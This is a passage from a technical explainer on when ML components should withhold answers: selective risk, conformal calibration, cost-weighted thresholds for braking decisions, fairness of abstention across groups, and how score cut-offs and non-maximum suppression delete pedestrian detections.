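which is a simple average that engineers can estimate from held-out examples.

Anyone relying on such a guarantee should check which error it covers, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. If a component answers 1% of its inputs and gets half of those answers wrong, only 0.5% of all inputs receive a wrong answer. That would satisfy a 1% limit on wrong answers across all inputs, even though half of the answers users receive are wrong.

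Conformal methods can also reduce the number of missing outputs. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to accept inputs and another to decide how many possible answers to return for each accepted input. A radiologist might receive "cyst or tumour" where a component limited to a single answer would have returned nothing. The method minimises the number of answers it returns, because a list of every possible diagnosis would not help the radiologist even though it would always include the correct one.

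If conditions change after calibration, new data are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) points to adaptive conformal inference, which tracks coverage as new data arrive. "Coverage" in this literature usually means how often the prediction set contains the right answer, not how often the component responds.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

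Chow's rule handles ambiguous inputs but not novel ones. A classifier trained on cats and dogs has to divide a probability of 1 between the two classes, even if the photograph shows a horse. It may give "dog" a probability of 0.99, and no reasonable threshold would reject that answer.

According to Hendrickx and colleagues, which inputs a model can reject depends on what it learns. Logistic regression, decision trees and standard neural networks learn how inputs relate to answers, so they can reject ambiguous inputs but not unfamiliar ones. Models of data density learn which inputs are common, so they can reject unfamiliar inputs but usually not ambiguous ones. A model of the joint distribution of inputs and answers can do both, but it is hard to estimate for inputs with many features, such as images.

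A practical system can put a separate novelty filter before the classifier and a confidence threshold after it. The filter works with any classifier and can use the same training data. Because it has no information about where the classifier makes mistakes, it may reject unusual inputs that the classifier would have classified correctly.

Recording which of the two checks withheld an answer helps identify the right remedy. More training examples can make an unfamiliar input familiar, but they will not resolve an ambiguity caused by missing information, such as when a pedestrian and a signpost look identical in a dark image. Resolving that ambiguity requires another sensor or a closer look.

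The two checks also need different tests. A risk-coverage curve or threshold guarantee based on ordinary test images gives no information about novelty. Hendrickx and colleagues advise including examples of the relevant type in the test data. For a car, these might be overturned lorries or people in costumes, but no test set can include every novel input.

### What selective risk leaves out

Selective risk is calculated only over the inputs that the model answers. Franc and colleagues note that the model's predictions for rejected inputs can therefore be arbitrary without affecting the risk. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, explicitly aims to minimise errors among the answers given, even if the system answers fewer questions. That is reasonable when a scientist can look elsewhere, but less so when the consumer of the output has to act immediately.

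Suppose a component processes 1,000 mammograms, 20 of which show cancer. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, it classifies 950 and gets 19 wrong, a selective risk of 2%. It abstains on the other 50, which include four of the cancers. At a threshold of 0.95, it classifies 800 and gets four wrong, so selective risk falls to 0.5%, but the 200 it abstains on include 14 of the cancers.

By the usual measure, the component has become four times better. Patients are probably safer if a radiologist reads all 200 mammograms that were left without a result. But if the hospital's software files those mammograms as normal, the threshold raises the number of unreported cancers from four to 14.

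The share of withheld answers that were right is a partial check on a threshold. Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, call this share the *reject accuracy* and argue that it should be no higher than 50%. Their method tries possible thresholds for each class and discards any that would withhold significantly more right answers than wrong ones. It then picks the remaining threshold with the highest accuracy among the answers given.

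On ImageNet, one setting of the method raised accuracy from 88.4% to 97.4% at 79.7% coverage. It withheld 203 answers per 1,000 images, and about 107 of these were right. In the earlier table, the method's test would allow withholding the 100 answers at 0.55, of which 55 are right, but not the 200 at 0.85 as well, because 225 of the 300 withheld answers would then be right. Chow's rule at $c = 0.1$ withholds all 300. The two rules reflect different value judgments. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues give a lost right answer roughly the same weight as an avoided error, whereas setting $c = 0.1$ treats an error as ten times as bad as a rejection.

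Neither count distinguishes harmless losses from dangerous ones. A team could weight each withheld answer by the harm its absence would cause, much as the conformal benchmark paper suggests using a loss that penalises abstention as well as error. For the mammograms, a withheld answer on a scan showing cancer would then have far more weight than one on a normal scan.

An average error rate can also hide a group of inputs with a much higher one. If a detector answers 900 daytime images with a 1% error rate and 100 night images with a 12% error rate, its selective risk is only 2.1%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses this with guarantees for groups of inputs. Such a guarantee covers only the answers given, so a component could meet it at night by rarely answering. Requiring a minimum coverage for each group would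 prevent that.

A component can abstain and still show the consumer the prediction it rejected. In *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which is about identifying molecules, a rejected prediction can remain as a lower-confidence candidate for an expert to examine. This suits a chemist better than a vehicle's planner with half a second to react, but even the planner could slow down for a "possible pedestrian".

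### When gating by confidence helps and when it fails

Raising a threshold does not always make the remaining answers more accurate. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) shows that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no *inversion zones*, which are bands of scores where the answers are more accurate than those above the band. Raising the threshold past such a band removes its more accurate answers from the average, so the average falls.

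In one of Doku's examples, which uses advertising data, 9.31% of sessions with low hand-tuned confidence scores ended in a conversion, such as a purchase, against 6.92% of medium-confidence sessions. A threshold between low and medium would have rejected the low-confidence sessions and kept the group that converted less often. A trained model using the same information put the groups in the right order, with conversion rates of 4.79%, 7.56% and 14.48% for low, medium and high confidence. Teams can compare outcome rates across confidence levels on held-out data before they deploy a threshold.

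Doku argues that the effect of withholding low-confidence predictions depends on why the system is uncertain. *Structural* uncertainty comes from too little data, as with a new user of a film-recommendation service. *Contextual* uncertainty comes from circumstances missing from the model's data, such as a change in a user's tastes. The experiments predicted film ratings and used the number of past ratings as the confidence score. For new users, withholding the least confident 25% of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012. When the test ratings came from a later period than the training ratings, the error fell from 1.027 with nothing withheld to 1.021 at 10% withheld, then rose to 1.035 at 25%, slightly worse than if the system had answered everything.

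Updating the thresholds on recent data did not help. With 15% of predictions withheld, the average error was 1.032, against 1.028 without the updates. The thresholds were applied to the number of past ratings, which contains no information about whether someone's tastes have changed, so moving the cut-off could not correct for such changes. Doku got better results by training five models and using their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty, which cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with 25% of predictions withheld.

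These effects are small, and the failure under drift comes from a single dataset of film ratings, so it would be rash to apply the numbers to a car. But the mechanism is general. If a pedestrian detector's confidence is high because it was trained on thousands of similar streets, its confidence will stay high after the city introduces a new kind of scooter.

Even a gate that passes Doku's test can withhold most of the model's right answers. In a test on 10,000 hospital stays, the model assigned each patient to a care pathway and was right 34.8% of the time. Accuracy on the cases it answered rose with every increase in the threshold, reaching 86.4% at 0.6. At that threshold, the model answered only about 8% of cases and withheld about 2,790 of its roughly 3,480 right answers. In Doku's proposed workflow, staff would review the withheld cases by hand, so the main drawback is the time this takes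 them.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures how far a component falls short of a perfect ranking, in which every right answer scores above every wrong one. In the earlier table, 910 of the 1,000 answers are right, so a perfect ranking would allow 91% coverage with no errors, but the actual selective risk at 90% coverage is 5%. The paper traces such gaps to five sources: noisy data, a model too weak for the task, confidence scores that rank answers poorly, too few validation examples, and practical problems such as a change in the inputs.

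Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, explains why calibration alone cannot fix a poor ranking. Calibration adjusts scores to match how often answers are right. If it changes every 0.85 to 0.80 and every 0.95 to 0.90, the order stays the same, and so does the risk-coverage curve. Calibration still matters for Chow's rule because the rule compares the score with $1-c$.

A common confidence measure for language models is entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one answer. A model that strongly favours a wrong answer also has low entropy, so the wrong answer passes the threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out examples but claims no formal guarantee if later questions differ from those examples.

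Rabanser shows that an attacker can also manipulate confidence scores to deny service while the model's accuracy stays high. A lender, for instance, could make its model appear uncertain about applicants from one neighbourhood and then decline to give them an answer. Rabanser's defence combines calibration audits with verifiable inference, which lets an outsider check the model's computation. The audit looks for artificial uncertainty by comparing scores with accuracy. It would flag a model that gives a group of applicants scores of 0.6 but is right about 95% of them.

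## When withholding a correct answer is the greater danger

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty, $c$, to every withheld answer. In practice, the penalty depends on the input, the state of the rest of the system and what the consumer does when it has no answer.

### A cost that varies

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, restate Chow's rule with a rejection cost $c(x)$ that depends on the input $x$. The cost can also depend on the state of the system, $s$, such as the car's speed or the number of cases waiting for a human. Let $L(a, y, s)$ be the cost of option $a$ when the truth is $y$. The best option is the one with the lowest expected cost:

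$$\min_a \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, L(a, y, s).$$

The options are each possible answer, withholding the answer, and anything else the system can do, such as slowing down.

If the component that receives a detector's output treats a missing detection as "nothing there", silently deleting a detection has the same effect as reporting "no pedestrian". When someone is on the road, the omission is therefore a wrong answer rather than a cautious middle course.

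Abstaining, even when declared, is never the best choice if its loss exceeds the expected loss from answering. Suppose a model finds ten classes equally likely, so any guess has a 90% chance of being wrong. If an error has a loss of 100 and abstaining has a loss of 95, guessing is still better because its expected loss is 90.

Casati, Noël and Yang (2021), in *On the Value of ML Models*, also count the benefit of a right answer. If $V_r$, $V_w$ and $V_0$ are the values of a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer, their rule is equivalent to answering when the probability of being right is at least

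$$\frac{V_0 - V_w}{V_r - V_w}.$$

When no answer is worth less than a wrong one, this number is negative and the component should always answer.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study on environmental data, reports that the benefit of sending uncertain cases to a reviewer depended on the cost of a miss. Deferral cost slightly more than full automation when a miss cost 5 (0.275 against 0.268), but 78.4% less when a miss cost 100. In a simulation, deferring to reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered the system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, because the policy assumed that they were always right.

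### Braking for a possible pedestrian

Suppose that hitting a pedestrian costs 1,000 units and braking for nobody costs 10. The detector has a candidate with probability $p$ of being a pedestrian. If the component keeps the detection, the car brakes, at an expected cost of $10(1-p)$. If it deletes the detection, the car drives on, at an expected cost of $1{,}000p$. Keeping it is better when

$$p \ge \frac{10}{1{,}010} \approx 1\%.$$

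A detection with a 5% chance of being right is therefore worth keeping. The default threshold of 0.25 in the Ultralytics detector would discard it. If the scores are accurate probabilities, that default makes sense only when a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm.

Now suppose a lorry is following closely, so that needless braking carries a loss of 200. The cut-off rises to $200/1{,}200$, or about 17%. If the only choices are to brake or drive on, the car should now ignore the 5% detection, even though the camera image and the detector's score have not changed.

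Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use the same rule. They define $\lambda$ as the number of false alarms a designer would accept to avoid one missed object, and keep a detection if its probability is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$. The two cases above correspond to $\lambda = 100$ and $\lambda = 5$. Engineers often tune detectors to maximise the F1 score, which balances missed objects against false alarms. They calculate that, for the detector in this study, this is the same as choosing $\lambda \approx 1.8$. A team that does this gives little weight to missed pedestrians, perhaps without discussing it.

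A car can also slow down without stopping. Suppose the expected loss from slowing down is 2 plus 100 times the probability that a pedestrian is present, because a slower car may still hit someone. The table gives the expected loss for each option.

| Probability of a pedestrian | Drive on | Slow down | Brake, road clear behind | Brake, lorry close behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 199.8 |
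| 1% | 10 | 3 | 9.9 | 198 |
| 5% | 50 | 7 | 9.5 | 190 |
| 10% | 100 | 12 | 9 | 180 |
| 70% | 700 | 72 | 3 | 60 |

With a clear road behind, slowing down is the best choice when the detection's probability is between about 0.2% and 7%. With the lorry behind, the range is 0.2% to 66%, assuming that slowing gently causes no more loss than it does on a clear road. Without the option to slow down, the best choice for the 5% detection with the lorry behind was to drive on, at an expected loss of 50. Slowing down reduces that loss to 7.

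The third option also changes what the detector should report. The planner can slow down for a possible pedestrian only if the detector reports one, so a detection is now worth passing on at 0.2%, with or without the lorry. A detector that discards everything below 17% prevents the planner from slowing down in most of the cases where it would have helped.

Real designs can have more steps. *VLM-VPI* (2026) has four levels of braking, from 0.2 g, which passengers barely notice, to a 1.0 g emergency stop. The trigger distances differ for children, adults and older people. In *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019) combined emergency braking with a planner that allows for uncertainty about where a pedestrian is. The combined system braked unnecessarily on fewer occasions than emergency braking alone.

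All this requires a probability, which designers may not have. They can instead compare each option's regret, which is how much more loss it causes than the best choice in hindsight. Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, show that when the evidence fits both answers, abstaining minimises the largest possible regret only if its worst-case regret is no greater than that of either answer. Driving on has a worst-case regret of 1,000, slowing down 102 and braking 10, so by this standard the car should brake. With the lorry behind, the worst-case regret of braking is 200, so the car should slow down.

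### Why the cost keeps changing

**Hard inputs may be the hazardous ones.** Suppose withholding an answer does 0.1 units of harm on average, and an error does 1 unit. That average could come from 900 easy inputs at 0.05 each and 100 hard ones at 0.55. Using the average, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold at 0.9. If the model has a confidence of 0.97 on the easy inputs and 0.7 on the hard ones, it answers the easy ones and withholds the hard ones. Withholding those 100 answers does 55 units of harm, whereas answering would have done 30, because the average understates the harm of withholding on hard inputs.

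Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear days that was meant to limit missed objects to 20%, but at night the detector missed 28–36%. Pedestrians are harder to detect in the dark and harder for a human driver to see, so the driver is a weaker backup when the detector misses more objects.

One response is to set the threshold using only the pedestrians most critical to safety. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) puts pedestrians in the foreground in this group and looks for the threshold at which the detector misses the fewest of them. If it misses none in the test images, engineers can lower the threshold further without adding foreground misses in those images, but they should check again before raising it. The detector could still miss foreground pedestrians in other images.

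**Longer silence does more harm.** The car in the earlier worksheet travels at 10 metres per second and needs 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the detector can give no output for 2.8 seconds and the car will still stop in time. After 3.3 seconds of silence, the car hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h, and after 3.8 seconds, at its full speed of 36 km/h. Because the harm rises from almost none to its maximum within a second, a component could reasonably wait for a better image early on, but it should accept weaker evidence as the deadline approaches.

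In other systems, the harm builds up steadily. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a social platform on which a harmful post does damage in every period it stays visible. The total harm from leaving it up is the harm per period multiplied by how long people keep viewing it.

**The harm from withholding an answer depends on how many other cases are waiting.** Lykouris and Weng criticise platforms for using fixed thresholds to decide which posts need human review, because these don't adjust for the backlog. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best policy passes a case to an expert only when the expected harm from an error exceeds the harm from adding one more case to the queue.

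Their formula for clearing a queue gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose an expert has a 50% chance of finishing a case in each round, every waiting case costs 0.01 per round and an error costs 1. If no more cases arrive, adding one to a queue of $b$ costs

$$\frac{0.01\,(b+1)}{0.5}.$$

With an empty queue this is 0.02, so the expert should see any answer with less than a 98% chance of being right. With nine cases waiting it is 0.2, and the cut-off falls to 80%. A language model's answer with a 90% chance of being right should therefore go to the expert when the queue is empty, but straight to the user when nine cases are waiting.

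### Asking people what a rejection costs

Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried to measure these harms for hate-speech detection. They recruited 160 people, including 24 for a pilot, and showed them a fictional social network's decisions about 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Some decisions were right, some were wrong, and in others the system rejected the case and left it to a human moderator.

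Half of the participants used magnitude estimation, in which people choose any number they like to express how strongly they agree or disagree. The researchers then rescaled each person's numbers to a range from −100 to 100. The results were:

| Decision | Value to users |
|---|---|
| Harmless post correctly left alone | 36.32 |
| Hateful post correctly identified | 18.15 |
| Case rejected and left to a moderator | −4.82 |
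| Harmless post wrongly identified as hateful | −16.69 |
| Hateful post missed | −28.08 |

The paper's discussion concludes that users mind a wrongly identified post more than missed hate speech, but its own figures show the reverse.

Putting these values into the formula from Casati and colleagues gives a threshold of 34% for answering "hateful" and 36% for answering "harmless". Both are below 50%, so a two-class system should never reject anything. Lammerts and colleagues found nearly the same when they tested three classifiers. On tweets from the same source as the training data, accepting every decision gave the highest value for all three. On tweets from another source, only one classifier did better by rejecting cases, and it rejected just 4.3% of them.

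They then set the value of correct decisions to zero, reasoning that users expect the platform to be right and that preventing harm matters more. The formula now gives thresholds of 71% and 83%. In the tests, the classifiers did best by rejecting 20–32% of cases from the familiar source. On the unfamiliar source, where they were right only about 63% of the time, they did best by rejecting at least 98%.

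So the same survey can support rejecting nothing or rejecting almost everything, depending on whether a right answer earns credit, and the survey results can't determine whether it should. The figure of −4.82 also covers a wide range of opinion. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, participants scored 0.92 for missed hate speech but −0.31, worse than chance, for rejections.

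### Who gets no answer

Abstention can also help some groups of people more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five datasets in which models were known to rely on misleading patterns. In one dataset, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them widened from 12 to 20 percentage points.

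In another dataset, of face photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more. This can happen when a model is usually wrong about a group. Suppose it is right about 40 people out of 100. Among its least confident answers, right and wrong ones are about equally common, so withholding 40 answers might remove 20 of each. That leaves 20 right answers out of 60, so accuracy drops from 40% to 33%. Jones and colleagues prove that accuracy falls in this way for a broad class of symmetric confidence distributions whenever it starts below 50%.

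A third dataset contained chest X-rays, and the task was to find fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients may not have a diagnosis yet, so they have the most to gain from a correct answer.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the model to minimise its error on whichever group it handles worst. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group, though this training requires group labels that developers may not have. The researchers left open what drawbacks abstention has and whether it is fair for some groups to get fewer answers.

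*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) offers a method for setting a separate rejection rate for each group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstaining on low confidence penalises small subgroups, and proposes abstaining only when the data contain enough evidence to rule out both possible answers.

However, equal rejection rates are not always the right aim. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer a mathematics question correctly. With the overall abstention rate set at 20%, the rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%. The rates varied more by age, at 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in years 9 to 11, most likely because the older pupils had harder questions. Equalising the rates across year groups would make the models guess more often about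 older pupils.

How much an uneven abstention rate matters depends on what happens to the people who get no answer. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider a lender whose model has little data on some groups. If the system withholds uncertain predictions, applicants from those groups go to manual review more often, where they wait longer and depend on one loan officer's judgement. They argue that this could be unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. They consider it legally safer to show the officer the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. It is unknown whether officers would then make better decisions, since people often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong.

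In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that the proportion of children they missed was 20.14% higher than the proportion of adults. The overall gaps for gender (1.19%) and skin tone (0.44%) were much smaller, although the detectors missed more women than men at night. Lowering the confidence threshold would help only those children for whom the model had produced a candidate box.

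### The case for a fixed threshold

The arguments so far favour a threshold that varies with the situation, but someone has to supply the costs. Cheng and colleagues think a cost is easier to state than a target rejection rate. That is plausible when both costs are in money, but much less so when one is a pedestrian's life. The result also depends on how people are asked. The other half of the hate-speech participants used a scale with 100 levels. With no credit for right answers, their replies imply a threshold of 74% for answering "harmless", compared with 83% from magnitude estimation.

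Rough estimates of the penalty for each error may be good enough if few cases fall near the cut-off. If the penalty for hitting a pedestrian in the braking example is anywhere from 500 to 2,000, the cut-off is between 0.5% and 2%, and a detection at 10% is worth keeping either way. But detectors produce many weak candidates. The one used by Taylor and colleagues returned about 150 boxes per image before any serious filtering, so a small change to a low cut-off could let in many more false ones.

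Teams can also limit the rate of misses instead of assigning a weight to each one. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) gives the example of a safety regulation that allows 1% of objects to go undetected. But such a limit doesn't control the number of false alarms. To get misses at night back down to 20%, Taylor and colleagues had to accept between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

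A fixed threshold is also easier to verify. By the earlier calculation, about 6,900 error-free examples are needed to show that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Ten thresholds for ten situations would each need that many. With several thresholds, the system must also recognise which situation it is in. If a faulty rear sensor misses the lorry behind, the car will brake hard in front of it.

Taylor and colleagues kept a single threshold as an option because it gives auditors one number to check for each value of $\lambda$. Setting a separate threshold for each type of weather brought no gain, with costs between 0.98 and 1.03 times those of the single threshold. This supports using one threshold across different weather when the costs stay the same, but not when the cost of braking has risen twentyfold. In fog, their more flexible method, which estimates a probability for each detection,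 rated some detections too low. Among those it rated at about 9%, 17% were real objects, so it would have deleted some that were worth keeping.

A compromise is to keep the detector's threshold fixed and very low, and let the planner weigh the consequences. The planner already has information about speed and following traffic that the detector lacks. Engineers can then verify the detector against one number, although they still have to verify the planner's decisions.

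Low thresholds also endanger people, such as the driver behind a car that brakes for a shadow. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake that usually waits for several consecutive sensor scans before it acts, to avoid needless stops. In tests with objects crossing the car's path, it braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, or 76%. It also braked in 1.12% of the cases where braking was unnecessary.

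Collisions are far rarer on the road than in the tests, so even the small second figure would mean many false alarms for each correct braking. If one crossing in 10,000 would otherwise end in an avoidable collision, the system would brake needlessly about 112 times for every 0.76 times it braked correctly. If a false alarm does 10 units of harm and a collision does 1,000, the false alarms would do about 1,120 units of harm and the correct braking would prevent at most 760. With a lorry close behind every time, the false alarms would do more than 22,000. Ordinary crossings probably cause fewer false alarms than the test cases did, which would reduce the harm.

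## Detections deleted inside an object detector

The neural network in an object detector can propose thousands of boxes for an image, and post-processing deletes nearly all of them. Most of the deleted boxes contain only background or repeat a better box around the same object, but post-processing sometimes deletes the only box around a pedestrian.

### From raw boxes to the final list

YOLO26, the detector used on the bus photograph, produces 8,400 candidate boxes for an image at a size of 640 pixels, according to Ultralytics. Each box has a score for every class. Post-processing then has four steps:

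1. Delete every box that scores below a cut-off.
2. Sort the remaining boxes by score.
3. Remove duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS).
4. Keep at most a fixed number of boxes, commonly 300.

Benchmarks tend to use a very low cut-off. *GTR* (2026) timed several YOLO detectors with a score cut-off of 0.001, an overlap limit of 0.7 and a cap of 300 boxes. The live demo on Ultralytics' *Get Started* page uses a cut-off of 0.25 and an overlap limit of 0.50. A detector's published accuracy can therefore include correct boxes that the same detector would delete in a product.

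### What the score cut-off removes

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured how the cut-off changes the share of people a detector misses. They used 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. Three of their eight detectors gave these miss rates:

| Detector | No cut-off | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
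| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |

The first column counts people for whom the detector returned no usable box. Any increase in the columns to its right comes from the cut-off. At 0.25, the cut-off deleted correct boxes for about 52,500 people in ALFNet's results, but only about 8,600 in Cascade R-CNN's. A cut-off that is safe for one detector may be dangerous for another, so a team that replaces its detector has to choose the cut-off again, using the costs discussed in the previous section.

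The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, which is how a pedestrian crossing in front of a car usually appears. Parked cars often hide people's legs, and hidden legs raised the miss rate more than a hidden head did.

Some detectors have further filters. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives*, split each candidate box vertically and delete it if the parts do not look enough like a pedestrian. They do this to prevent false alarms, but such a filter could also delete the box around someone half hidden by a van.

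### Greedy NMS, line by line

NMS measures overlap by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}.$$

It is 0 for boxes that do not touch and 1 for identical boxes. The standard algorithm, greedy NMS, appears in Luo, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *NMS-Loss*, in roughly this form:

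```
Input: boxes B with their scores, overlap limit N
1  K = empty list
2  while B is not empty:
3      m = the box in B with the highest score
4      move m from B to K
5      for each box b still in B:
6          if IoU(m, b) >= N:
7              delete b
8  return K
```

Line 1 creates an empty list for the boxes to keep. Lines 2 to 4 repeatedly take the best remaining box and keep it. Lines 5 to 7 delete every other box that overlaps it by at least the limit, on the assumption that they show the same object. Line 8 returns the kept boxes.

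Suppose two pedestrians stand side by side. Each has a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and the second box is 12 pixels to the right of the first. They share 28 × 100 = 2,800 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,800 = 5,200, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{2{,}800}{5{,}200} \approx 0.54.$$

The detector gives the first person a score of 0.95 and the second 0.94. With an overlap limit of 0.5, line 7 deletes the second person's box. The high score makes no difference, because line 3 uses scores only to decide which box comes first, and line 6 tests only the overlap. The planner receives one pedestrian with a score of 0.95 and no information about the other.

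For two boxes of the same size, side by side, the overlap is $(w-d)/(w+d)$, where $w$ is the width of each box and $d$ is the distance between their centres. With a limit of 0.5, the detector therefore deletes one box whenever the centres are no more than a third of a width apart. For people half a metre wide at the same distance from the camera, that is about 17 centimetres.

Boxes can also overlap in the image when the people are well apart on the road. If a person 10 metres away fills a box of 40 by 100 pixels, a person of the same size 12 metres away fills one of about 33 by 83. If the smaller box lies entirely inside the larger, the overlap is 0.69, and NMS deletes the detection of the person two metres behind.

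The number of boxes NMS deletes also depends on the order of their scores. If three people stand in a row, 12 pixels apart, and the middle person's box scores highest, NMS deletes the other two boxes. If the left box scores highest, NMS deletes the middle box but keeps the right one, because its overlap with the left box is only 0.25. A small change in the scores can therefore change the count from one image to the next.

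The car may still stop for the person whose box the detector kept. The deletion is more dangerous when a child runs out from beside a parent, because the child has no box until they have moved far enough from the parent.

### One person in eleven

Huang, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *NMS by Representative Region*, measured how many correct boxes non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes on CrowdHuman, a set of photographs of dense crowds. Instead of running a detector, they took the annotated box for each of the 99,481 people in the validation set, gave every box a score of 1.0 and put the boxes in random order. NMS with an overlap limit of 0.5 kept 90,232 boxes and deleted the other 9,249, or 9.3%.

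This isolates the effect of NMS, but the figure is not a strict minimum for real detectors. A real detector produces several boxes per person, and NMS might keep a badly placed spare box where it would delete the exact one. Errors can instead increase the loss by pushing the boxes of two people closer together. CrowdHuman is far more crowded than most streets, so the loss in ordinary traffic should be smaller.

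A second result from the same paper, using a trained model, suggests that the problem occurs in practice. Huang and colleagues changed NMS to compare only the visible part of each person. In one of their examples, two full-body boxes overlap by 0.63 but the visible parts by only 0.18, so NMS keeps both people. With the same model, this change raised the share of people found from 88.6% to 93.3%, or about 4,700 more people. The method needs a model that predicts two boxes per person and training images with the visible parts marked by hand, which Guo and colleagues consider a significant burden.

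### Raising the overlap limit

The simplest change is to raise the limit. At 0.7, NMS deleted only about 1% of the perfect boxes. But a real detector also produces duplicates, and a higher limit lets more of them through. Huang and colleagues ran a trained detector with a limit of 0.7 and counted the boxes scoring above 0.5. About 50,000 of these were redundant or false. That is roughly a third of the total, which the paper gives as about 15,000, evidently a misprint for 150,000.

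The harm from these extra boxes would depend on where they are. A duplicate box on a real pedestrian makes the car brake for someone who is there, though it may make the pedestrian count wrong. A false box on an empty road can cause an unnecessary emergency stop. Huang and colleagues' total does not separate duplicates from false boxes.

No single overlap limit solves this. Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) point out in *Learning non-maximum suppression* that suppression has to be wide enough to remove every duplicate detection but narrow enough to keep the detection of the next person. Many limits do both when people are far apart, but in a crowd there may be no such limit.

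### Changing how suppression works

**Soft-NMS** lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it. In a simple version, the new score is the old one multiplied by 1 − IoU. The second pedestrian's score falls from 0.94 to 0.43, still above a cut-off of 0.25. If that person were half hidden and their box had started at 0.50, its score would fall to 0.23 and the cut-off would delete it. Lowering the cut-off would keep the box, but Huang and colleagues note that Soft-NMS already leaves many false boxes where people overlap heavily.

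**Adaptive NMS** uses an extra network to estimate how crowded each part of the image is, and raises the overlap limit in crowded areas. Estimating the density is difficult, and engineers still have to decide by hand which limit suits which density. The method can also fail when the predicted boxes are slightly misplaced. For example, if two pedestrians have a true overlap of 0.54 and the method therefore sets the limit at 0.55, it still deletes one of their boxes if the predicted boxes overlap by 0.60.

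**A training loss** can teach the network to draw boxes that NMS is less likely to delete. Luo and colleagues run NMS during training, when the labels show which person each box belongs to. If a kept box $b_m$ deletes a box $b_i$ that belongs to someone else, the network receives the penalty

$$L_{\text{push}} = -\ln\bigl(1-\mathrm{IoU}(b_i,b_m)\bigr)\,s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the deleted box's score. The penalty grows with the overlap, so the network learns to move the boxes apart. On CityPersons, a set of street images, this cut the miss rate from 11.20% to 10.61%. A second penalty, for duplicates that NMS fails to remove, brought it down to 10.08%.

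This adds no work once the detector is in use, but it requires retraining and handles only one class of object. It also cannot prevent the deletion of the second pedestrian in the example. Luo and colleagues apply the penalty only when the predicted boxes overlap more than the true ones, because otherwise the network would learn to draw boxes in the wrong place. If the true boxes overlap by 0.54, a limit of 0.5 will delete one of them even if the network predicts both perfectly. The main results cover only people who are at least 65% visible, which leaves out many of the hardest cases.

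A second network can replace non-maximum suppression (NMS). In *A Convnet for Non-Maximum Suppression*, Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2015) trained one to compare each box with its neighbours and rescore it. On artificial images of overlapping handwritten digits, it reached an average recall of 79.5%, against 60.2% for greedy NMS with its best overlap limit. The pattern of neighbouring boxes therefore contains useful information that a fixed limit ignores, although digits are much simpler than crowds.

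### Detectors without NMS

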